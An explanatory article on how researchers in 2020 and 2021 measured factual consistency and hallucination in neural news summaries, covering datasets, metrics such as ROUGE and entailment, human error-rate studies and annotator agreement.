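# Measuring factual consistency in generated summaries and dialogue: the metrics and benchmarks of 2020 and 2021, and their use on chat models

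## What does it mean for generated text to be factually consistent?

A generated text is factually consistent with its source, or faithful to it, when every statement in the text follows from the source. A program that summarises a news article or bases a chat reply on an encyclopedia passage can write fluent sentences that the source does not support. Researchers began to study this problem seriously in the late 2010s, when neural networks became good enough to write readable summaries, and most of the early definitions, data and methods come from news summarisation.

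### Abstractive summaries and two news datasets

An extractive summariser copies important sentences from the source, while an abstractive one paraphrases, producing phrases that appear nowhere in the source. Abstraction is a matter of degree, ranging from light editing of one sentence to condensing several in new words. Copying rarely introduces factual errors, and *FEQA* (2020) reports that they become more frequent as a system's sentences overlap less with the source.

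*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains that the abstractive systems of that period had two parts. An encoder network turns the source into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a decoder network uses them to produce the summary word by word. Training raises the probability of the words in a reference summary, which is a human-written summary included in the dataset. This objective doesn't check words against the source, so training may penalize a wrong surname no more than a harmless synonym.

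Nearly all the early work used two datasets. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two news outlets with their "highlights", bullet points that editors wrote for each story, joined into one reference summary. It began in 2015 as a fill-in-the-blank reading test. News stories put the important facts first, so a system can score well by copying the opening sentences. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to select the important sentences in 100 of the articles, and nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third of the text. Copying the first three sentences scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary that runs from 0 to 100. Ten abstractive systems scored between 39.5 and 41.5.

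Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to make copying useless. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, cut off the opening sentence of each, and used that sentence as the reference summary of what remained. Their own comparison shows how far apart the datasets are:

| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
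| Average reference summary length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 from copying the article's opening | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |

XSum uses the opening sentence of a news article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source, but the body of an article need not repeat what the opening sentence says. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, noticed that a person's first name, for instance, often appeared only in the removed sentence, and they had to put that sentence back before their annotators could judge the summaries. A system trained on such pairs repeatedly sees summaries with facts that their sources lack.

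### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

The standard example and most of the vocabulary come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). In a BBC article, Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. Labour's Sadiq Khan is his likely main rival, and Boris Johnson is the sitting mayor. Maynez and colleagues gave the article to five summarisers, one of which produced a faithful summary: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."

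The other four made errors. Content that the source does not support is called hallucination, and it comes in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misstates the source's own material. For example, one system described Khan as a former mayor of London. The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but gives no grounds for calling him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that no reader could infer from the source. Another system wrote of a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", though no Nigel appears in the article.

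Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. One of the summaries dated the election to 2016, as did the journalist's reference summary, and the date is correct but not in the article. Faithfulness must therefore be distinguished from factuality, which is truth about the world regardless of what the source contains. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes fact checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which tests it against one document that may itself be wrong. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. A summary that adds a correct date from elsewhere is "accurate but inconsistent", in the phrase of *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), though researchers disagree on whether to count such additions as errors.

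Studies differ in how they define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues classify an error by whether its content comes from the source or is new. Huang and colleagues treat their own distinction as the same one, but they call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. One summariser called Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate, which the article neither supports nor contradicts. That error is extrinsic under Huang's definition but intrinsic under Maynez's, because its words come from the article. The classifications are reversed for "Nigel", which is new material that also contradicts the name in the article. Counts of the two kinds are comparable only between studies that used the same definition.

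### Entailment

Entailment, also called natural language inference or NLI, is the formal counterpart of "following from the source." The task is to decide whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the article's statement that Johnson will step down next year after two terms entails that Johnson has been mayor before this year. It contradicts the claim that he will stay for another five years. It leaves open whether he will write a book, so that claim is labelled neutral. Crowd workers labelled large collections of sentence pairs in this way, which made it possible to train models for the task.

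Kryściński, McCann and colleagues define a summary as consistent if the source entails every statement in it. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that neutral statements therefore fail along with contradictory ones, because a summary should contain only information from its document. This definition does not measure how much of the document a summary covers. Maynez and colleagues point out that any article entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies only that sentence is perfectly faithful, however little of the story it covers. Because faithfulness is only one of several requirements for a summary, a faithfulness score should be paired with a measure of content.

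### Why word overlap misses the errors

Until about 2019, the usual metric for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. ROUGE is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the generated text found in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference found in the generated text). BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation, is based on precision.

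Wang and colleagues show the weakness with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which only adds "not". The two sentences have opposite meanings, but all seven words of the original recur in the eight-word negation, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.93. ROUGE-2 is still 0.77, because five word pairs appear in both sentences, out of six in the original and seven in the negation. ROUGE weights every word equally, so the "not" that reverses the meaning counts for only a small part of the score.

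Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) produced the same effect on a larger scale in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. They took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and swapped dates, places and people within each text, for example giving a person's birth date as his wedding date. The corrupted texts still scored 97 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the originals.

Another fault of ROUGE is that it compares a summary only with the reference, never with the source article. A dataset usually supplies one reference per article, although many summaries would be acceptable, so a faithful summary that selects other facts loses points. Conversely, the reference in the mayoral example contains "2016", so a system scores higher for adding a date that is not in the article. XSum references routinely contain such additions, so overlap with them can reward the behaviour that a faithfulness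 metric should catch.

BERTScore, a later metric, replaces exact matching with similarity. It uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent each word in its context as a vector, then matches each word of the summary with the most similar word in the reference, so synonyms get credit. It does not fix either problem, because it still compares the summary with the reference, and one wrong name or number still has little effect on an average over all the words. Two different birth years also have similar vectors, so replacing one with the other lowers the score only slightly.

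A reader could not tell from the ROUGE-1 scores alone which of the mayoral summaries were false. The faithful sentence scored highest, at 66.7, but the one that called Goldsmith a former candidate scored 50.0. The one in which a UKIP leader named Nigel Goldsmith had already won the election scored 45.7, well above the 35.3 for the summary about Khan.

### How researchers test a metric

A metric here means any automatic procedure that gives a text a faithfulness score. Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same generated texts, which is called meta-evaluation. They report the results using a few different statistics.

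Correlation suits judgements on a scale. Pearson's coefficient divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one set falls in a straight line as the other rises. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's compares items two at a time and measures how often both sets put the pair in the same order. Some papers multiply these coefficients by 100.

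ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgements of factual consistency. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had five people rate each of the summaries that 13 systems generated for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the consistency ratings was at most 0.08 with one reference summary per article, and it did not improve with ten. When they compared rankings of the systems instead, Kendall's coefficient was only about 0.27. Wang and colleagues used other summaries and yes-or-no judgements of each sentence, and found a Pearson correlation for ROUGE-1 of 0.29 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.13 on XSum. For BERTScore, the correlation was 0.28 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.03 on XSum. The figures differ a good deal between studies because the systems and rating scales differ, but all are too low for word overlap to be used to detect errors.

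Where the human label is simply "consistent" or "inconsistent", accuracy seems the natural measure. It misleads when one label dominates. Laban and colleagues therefore chose balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

TP is the number of consistent texts the metric passes, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of inconsistent texts it rejects, and FP is the number it passes.

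In SummEval, one of the six datasets, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a metric that labels every summary "consistent" has an accuracy of 90.6% even though it catches no errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries (100%) and on inconsistent ones (0%), is 50%, the same as guessing. A metric that passes 80% of the consistent summaries and catches 70% of the inconsistent ones has a lower plain accuracy, about 79%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 75%.

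Most metrics produce a score between 0 and 1, so users have to choose a threshold below which a text counts as inconsistent. Laban and colleagues chose one for each dataset, using labelled examples set aside for the purpose. A user with no labelled examples has to guess the threshold, and may get worse results than those published. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this choice by considering all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

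The human labels need a test of their own, and the usual one is kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators each marked 90% of summaries as consistent at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for more.

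### The first counts, 2017 to 2019

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) believed they were the first to study factual inconsistency in abstractive summarisation. They worked on turning the first sentence of a news story, about 30 words, into a headline of about eight. For a sentence about the postponed repatriation of Bosnian Muslims, a standard neural system generated a headline saying that the Muslims themselves were postponed, yet the headline got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.57. Cao and colleagues read 100 of the system's headlines and marked 68 as faithful, 27 as fake and 5 as too incomplete to judge. They then built a system that extracts short statements of fact from the source sentence and gives them to the summariser as a second input. This reduced the number of fake headlines from 27 to 6.

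Goodrich and colleagues measured factual accuracy by training models to extract triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963), from the generated summary and the reference summary. They kept only the triples whose subject and relation occur in both texts, and computed the share of the generated ones that match. If the generated summary gives Pitt's birth year as 1961, factual accuracy is 0 while ROUGE-1 is 0.83. The metric compares the summary with the reference, although later papers, including the one by Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, describe it as a comparison with the source document. It also ignores invented facts on matters that the reference leaves out, so it misses many extrinsic hallucinations. In Goodrich and colleagues' human evaluation, a system that wrote Wikipedia introductions had an error rate of about 17%. *FactSim* (2026) still uses this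 approach, but it extracts the triples with GPT-4 and compares them by similarity of meaning. On a small set of example sentences, it scored entailed statements above contradictory ones, which ROUGE and BERTScore did not do consistently.

Falke and colleagues studied summaries of whole CNN/DailyMail articles. They had nine crowd workers check each summary, sentence by sentence, for three systems and 100 articles, and counted a summary as incorrect if it contained any error. The shares of incorrect summaries were 8%, 26% and 25%. The system with the lowest share also rewrote the least and had the lowest ROUGE scores. Typical errors joined a subject to the wrong part of a sentence, as in "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

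Falke and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by using an entailment model to pick, from several candidate summaries produced by each system, the one whose sentences the article best supports. With one such model, the share of incorrect summaries on the test articles rose from 26% to 29%. A stronger model, based on BERT, cut errors from 42% to 28% on a separate sample, but they concluded that off-the-shelf entailment models were not yet fit for the task.

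The last of these counts comes from the critique by Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, who read 200 summaries from randomly chosen abstractive systems and found consistency errors in 60 (30%). Some errors were serious, such as a summary that described a teacher opening fire when the teacher in the article had tackled a student gunman.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues drew on this work for the claim that motivated the field. Citing all four studies, they wrote that up to 30% of abstractive summaries contain factual inconsistencies, and that errors at this level make the summaries "virtually useless in practice". Later citations dropped the "up to" and the details behind the figure. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) credits Cao and colleagues with finding that about 30% of summaries by abstractive models contain errors,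 but they had counted 27 headlines out of 100 from a single system. For a sample of that size, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. The four studies, none of which looked at XSum, together support a looser claim that between 8% and 30% of summaries contain errors, depending on the system and the task, with more errors where systems rewrote more.

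## How often did the summarisers of 2020 and 2021 depart from their sources?

Three larger human studies followed the early counts, and all three included XSum. Depending on the study and the system, roughly 40% to 97% of the XSum output was unfaithful, compared with 5% to 75% on CNN/DailyMail. The figures vary partly because the systems and their training data differed, and partly because the studies counted unfaithful output differently.

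Researchers trained each of these systems on a single dataset. General-purpose chat models have since replaced them, so these rates describe only obsolete systems. The rates still matter because the summaries that people labelled in these studies became test data for the automatic metrics.

### Hallucinations on XSum

Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from the XSum test set and collected summaries of each from four systems. One was a pointer-generator, a recurrent network that can copy words straight from the article. Another was a convolutional network that receives information about the article's topics along with its text. The other two were Transformers, the network design behind most later language models, with one trained from random initial weights and the other from the weights of BERT.

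Including the reference summaries, there were 2,500 texts. Three trained annotators compared each one with its article, highlighted every span that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had highlighted the same word. The table gives percentages of summaries.

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
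|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Reference summaries | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

The model initialised from BERT had a hallucination rate only two points lower than the pointer-generator's, but its unsupported spans were shorter, averaging 6.1 words instead of 8.5.

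The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Among summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, the share that were true ranged from 3% for the pointer-generator to 10% for the BERT-based system. This is the basis for the paper's much-quoted finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. But the test was strict, because everything in the summary had to be true and all three annotators had to agree. A summary that added a correct date and an invented name therefore counted as false. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) judged names, dates and numbers one at a time, in summaries from a stronger pretrained system called BART. They found that about half of those the system had added were true.

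### Copying and faithfulness

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab asked whether errors depend on how much a system copies. They sorted generated sentences into exact copies of a source sentence, continuous parts of one, source sentences with words deleted, and fusions of several source sentences. They also counted the three-word sequences that do not occur in the source.

A pointer-generator trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly copied its source. Of its sentences, 35% were exact copies of source sentences and another 34% were unbroken pieces of them. Only 7% of its three-word sequences were new, compared with 91% when the same design was trained on XSum. For BERTSum, a summariser built on BERT, the share of new sequences was 23% on CNN/DailyMail and 91% on XSum. How much a system rewrites therefore depends more on its training data than on its architecture.

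Durmus and colleagues excluded from the human evaluation any summary sentences copied from the source, whole or as an unbroken piece, since these are almost certain to be faithful. They also removed nonsensical sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3", on which annotators could not agree. Crowd workers then judged 200 of the remaining sentences for each system and dataset. The faithfulness score is the share of workers who called a sentence faithful, averaged over the sentences.

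| | New three-word sequences, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | New three-word sequences, XSum | Faithful, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% | 97% | 40% |
| FastRL (selects sentences, then rewrites them) | 50% | 68% | | |
| BottomUp (selects words, then writes) | 42% | 64% | | |
| Convolutional network | | | 99% | 39% |
| BERTSum | 39% | 95% | 98% | 61% |

The two systems tested on both datasets score 30 and 34 points lower on XSum. Durmus and colleagues conclude that these models show a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness.

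The trade-off between rewriting and faithfulness is hard to see within CNN/DailyMail. FastRL produced nearly four times as many new sequences as the pointer-generator and was almost as faithful, while BERTSum produced three times as many and was far more faithful. The large drop in faithfulness is between CNN/DailyMail and XSum. But many of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported details, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of bad training examples.

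The type of error also varied with the training data. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the source, typically by wrongly combining parts of it. In one summary, the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. Systems trained on XSum more often added information that was not in the source.

### Seven types of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, replaced the yes-or-no label with seven types of error. Three concern a single statement (who did what, and in what circumstances), two concern the links between statements, and two cover statements that nobody could check against the source.

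Their examples all use one short text. It says that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. It also says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA and later run successful trials to make the vaccine, and that they think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

| Type of error | Example of a wrong summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
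|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate: the wrong action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | 4–11% | 10–16% |
| Entity: the wrong person or thing | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | 25–56% | 24–32% |
| Circumstance: the wrong time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | 0–13% | 11–23% |
| Coreference: a pronoun with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They" doubt that a vaccine will be ready, where the summary has not mentioned any scientists | 15–39% | 0–1% |
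| Discourse link: the wrong order or causal connection | Scientists run the trials first and sequence the DNA afterwards | 0–9% | 0–1% |
| Out of article: information that the source lacks | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 4–17% | 34–45% |
| Grammar: too garbled to have a meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | 10–24% | 1–13% |

The percentages are the share of a system's incorrect summaries that contain each kind of error, and the ranges run from the lowest system to the highest. One system's percentages can add up to more than 100 because a summary may contain several kinds of error.

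Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries. Five systems each summarised 250 CNN/DailyMail articles, and four each summarised 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test labelled each sentence. A summary counted as incorrect if a majority of them saw an error in at least one sentence.

By that rule, 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were incorrect. The paper reports 60% for the two datasets combined, but the rates it gives for each system average about 65%. The most common errors on XSum were added information and wrong entities. On CNN/DailyMail they were wrong entities and pronouns with unclear referents. The XSum summaries had almost no coreference or discourse errors because they are only one sentence long.

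Pretraining helped much more on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. The two pretrained systems on CNN/DailyMail, BERTSum and BART, had errors in about a quarter of their summaries, compared with 63% for BottomUp and 75% for a plain recurrent network. On XSum, the BERT-based Transformer still had errors in 84% of its summaries, and the other three systems had errors in 90% to 97%.

### Why the rates differ

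Error rates varied most by dataset. In the FRANK data, a pointer-generator made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it could copy from the source, and in 97% of its XSum summaries, where it had learned to rewrite.

The rate also depends on which systems are tested. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) quotes 25% from the CNN/DailyMail study by Falke and colleagues, well below FRANK's 43%. But FRANK's average includes the plain recurrent network, and without it the average falls to 35%.

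A CNN/DailyMail summary has about three sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole summary incorrect. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, an error rate of 17% per sentence would make 43% of the summaries incorrect. An XSum summary has only one sentence, so the gap between the datasets is wider per sentence than in the headline figures, which count whole summaries.

Leaving out copied sentences makes a system look less faithful, whereas leaving out weak systems makes the overall results look better. The pointer-generator's 70% faithfulness in the *FEQA* study covers only the 30% of its CNN/DailyMail sentences that were not copied from the source, either whole or as an unbroken piece of a sentence. If all the copied sentences were faithful, about 91% of its sentences would be faithful. A copied sentence can still count as an error under FRANK's rules, for example if it begins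 with "he" and the summary has not said who he is.

Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from the collection that Maynez and colleagues had already annotated, yet they report error rates of 84% to 97%, compared with 73% to 79% in the earlier study. The rule for combining annotators explains the difference. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to highlight the same word. FRANK required only two of three to see an error somewhere in the sentence, and it also counted garbled grammar. Before the strict rule was applied in the earlier study, 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%) had at least one highlighted hallucination, almost the same as FRANK's 92%.

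### What unsupported references teach a system

Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% of the reference summaries departed from their sources, a rate as high as those for the systems. One XSum reference, for example, begins "Plaid Cymru leader Leanne Wood", where the article has only "Ms Wood". References taken from article highlights can also be mere teasers. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) found a CNN/DailyMail reference that consists only of "Bachelorette spoiler alert".

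Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, checked the names, dates and numbers in the XSum references against the articles. Only 62,700 of the 204,000 training examples had all of them in the article. About 30% of CNN/DailyMail summaries had at least one that was missing from the article. Matching strings overstates the problem somewhat, since a reader can sometimes infer a date or a full name that the article doesn't state.

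When a reference summary gives a first name that the article lacks, a system in training can learn to predict it only from associations in other articles. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a likely case. PEGASUS, a pretrained summariser, named "Ivan Watson" in a summary about Americans it was too dangerous to evacuate. The article does not mention Watson, but he is a CNN correspondent who appears in other training articles about Yemen.

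Narayan, Zhao and colleagues give another example, an article about a footballer named Leahy who was moving from Falkirk to Walsall. PEGASUS and several of its variants called him Paddy, Liam, Declan and Conor, but his first name is Luke. A journalist who adds a first name usually knows it, whereas the system has learned that a first name belongs there and fills in a plausible one. This would explain why the additions in system summaries were so often false.

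Experiments that change the training data support this account. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained BART on 50,000 XSum examples at a time and varied the share of examples whose reference summary named something absent from the article. As that share rose, fewer of the names, dates and numbers in the output were true, according to their automatic classifier. The ROUGE score went up, as expected when the test references contain the same kind of additions.

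Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept all the examples but ignored the unsupported words. They trained a detector on human-labelled summaries, ran it over the references, and then trained the summariser to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i M_i \log p(s_i \mid D, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $D$ is the article and $s_i$ is the $i$-th word of the reference. $M_i$ is 1 if the detector finds the word supported and 0 if it does not. Ordinary training is the case in which every $M_i$ is 1. Seven people rated the summaries of 50 test articles, and the average share of "factual" ratings rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. This is the best evidence that unsupported references cause hallucination, since people did the judging and the intervention targeted the suspect words, though 50 articles is a small sample.

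Removing whole examples has given weaker results. When Narayan, Zhao and colleagues trained PEGASUS only on the 62,700 clean examples, human faithfulness ratings on a five-point scale rose from 4.20 to 4.39 for 50 test articles with clean references and from 3.15 to 3.37 for 50 without.

Guo and colleagues used three automatic metrics to select the most consistent 58% of XSum. A BART model trained on this selection scored better on all three metrics than one trained on the full set, but on two of them a model trained on a random 58% did almost as well. They had no human judgements to show whether their selection was better than a random one.

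Filtering out poorly supported training examples can also lower ROUGE scores. In *CaPE*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the quarter of XSum with the best-supported names, and its scores fell by 9% to 18%. Some of that loss may be harmless, given what ROUGE rewards on this dataset, but a model trained on fewer examples also learns less about what to include. For clinical summaries, where data is scarcer, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) proposes rewriting the unsupported parts of references instead of discarding the examples.

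Loss truncation, a method that needs less compute, drops the training examples whose references the model assigns the lowest probability, on the assumption that their sources don't support them. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that this assumption often fails and that many hallucinations remain.

Bad references can't fully explain the errors, because the systems also misstated information in the articles. Between 17% and 20% of the system summaries in the study by Maynez and colleagues contained an intrinsic hallucination, compared with 7.4% of the references. Some of the cases in the references were harmless, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 XSum summaries by BART and classed 60% of the errors as extrinsic, which they trace partly to the references.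 They attribute most of the other 40% to the difficulty of combining information from distant parts of an article.

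## Do people agree on what counts as unfaithful?

The error rates reported so far are based on human judgements, and people judging the same summary often disagree. Some disagreements are about the definition of "unfaithful", mainly whether a summary may add true information that its source lacks. Others arise because one person notices an error that another misses.

### True additions

Maynez and colleagues accept an unsupported addition if it is correct and makes the summary better, though they note that researchers had reached no consensus on this. They argue that people who write summaries naturally draw on what they already know, as when a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Laban and colleagues count any unsupported content as inconsistent, whether or not it is true. When they reused the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, they merged intrinsic and extrinsic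 hallucinations into a single "inconsistent" label. They did so because the earlier study had found that most additions were false, a practical reason that weakens as systems improve.

Cao, Dong and Cheung labelled the same summaries for both support in the article and truth, so their data show how much the choice of standard matters. They checked each name, date and number in 800 XSum summaries generated by BART against the article, and looked up any that the article did not support on Wikipedia or Google. In one article, a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament about asylum seekers. The summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct but do not appear in the article.

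| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Under the strict rule, 32% of these details are errors. If true additions are acceptable, the figure is 17%.

The choice also affects what information a detector needs. Checking whether a name or number occurs in the article was 93% accurate at separating supported details from unsupported ones, but only 81% accurate at separating true details from false ones. Cao, Dong and Cheung reached 91% on the second task with a classifier that compares the probability a language model assigns to the detail with and without the article. A metric that only compares a text with its source applies the strict rule, so it will mark down "Jean-Claude" along with an invented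 name.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Annotators first decide whether they can understand the text, since they can't check a sentence if it's unclear who "he" is. They then decide whether the source supports everything in the text. A statement passes if a "generic hearer" would agree with it when "according to the source" is put in front. For example, "According to the article, Mr Juncker spoke to the European Parliament" passes, but "According to the article, Mr Juncker is President of the European Commission" fails because the article doesn't state it, even though it was true.

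AIS therefore follows the strict rule, but it doesn't treat the addition as a mistake. Annotators judge only where the information came from, so they don't have to research whether it is true. Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on two sets of conversational answers, a set of summaries and a set of sentences describing tables, and concluded that it could serve as a common framework for all of them. One drawback, raised in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), is that a yes-or-no verdict on a whole document doesn't show readers where the support is. That paper has annotators judge each sentence of the source separately.

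The generic hearer is harder to define. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of an article which says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators who follow golf know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, so they will read the article as saying the same thing. Others will find no mention of six Masters wins, and AIS doesn't specify whether its hearer knows what the jacket means.

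### How closely annotators agree

Besides kappa, studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers a dollar per summary for yes-or-no judgements, with three workers per summary. The workers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues also tried crowdsourcing, but found the agreement and quality too low to rely on, so they labelled 1,434 sentences themselves. Those labels may well be better, but Laban and colleagues could not compute agreement for them because each summary had only one annotator.

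Agreement improves with more workers. Later papers cite the CNN/DailyMail study by Falke and colleagues for this, but they give different numbers. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues report that kappa reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between three workers and experts, rising to at most 0.74 with more than nine workers. Laban and colleagues write that high agreement takes as many as eight workers. By all three accounts, the usual three workers are too few.

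Pagnoni and colleagues nevertheless used three workers for FRANK and got better results. Kappa was 0.58 among the workers, over 4,942 sentences, and 0.86 between their majority verdict and one expert, over 201 of those sentences. The 0.86 is higher partly because a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes. If three workers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. The fair comparison for the 0.86 is the 0.65 from the earlier study, which also measured agreement between three workers and experts.

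Pagnoni and colleagues credit the improvement to their seven error types, which give workers something more definite to look for than "factual", and to their procedure. Workers took a tutorial, had to score above 85% on a qualifying test, and saw sentences with planted errors throughout the task to check their attention. They judged single sentences because agreement was lower in a pilot where people rated whole summaries on a scale. Nobody has run the same task with the training but without the error types, so the separate effects of the two are unknown. Workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of only 0.39 where all three workers saw an error.

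| | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, XSum | Crowd workers | Sentences | α = 0.34 |
| Wang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | Crowd workers | Sentences | α = 0.51 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Crowd workers who passed a test | Sentences | κ = 0.58 |
| Maynez and colleagues | Trained annotators, after two pilot studies | Words | κ = 0.67–0.73 |
| Cao, Dong and Cheung | Two of the authors and three graduate students | Names, dates and numbers | κ = 0.81 |

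Agreement rises down the table as the annotators become better prepared and the units smaller, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell which matters more. Maynez and colleagues also measured agreement on whether the hallucinated summaries were true, and kappa was 0.88 to 0.91. Their annotators agreed more on truth, which they could look up, than on whether the source supported the summary. So the strict rule can't be defended on practical grounds by saying that truth is too subjective to judge.

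### Labels for borderline cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, gave the disputed cases labels of their own. Their 750 summaries come from ten language models of 2024, each summarising the same 75 passages. They chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries, so the set is deliberately hard. Annotators marked spans of text with one of three labels:

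- "Unwanted" is a clear hallucination that the passage contradicts, or that is neither supported nor true.
- "Benign" is a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, because world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it.
- "Questionable" is a case where the answer may depend on whom you ask.

A summary with no marked spans is "consistent", and any other summary takes the worst label among its spans.

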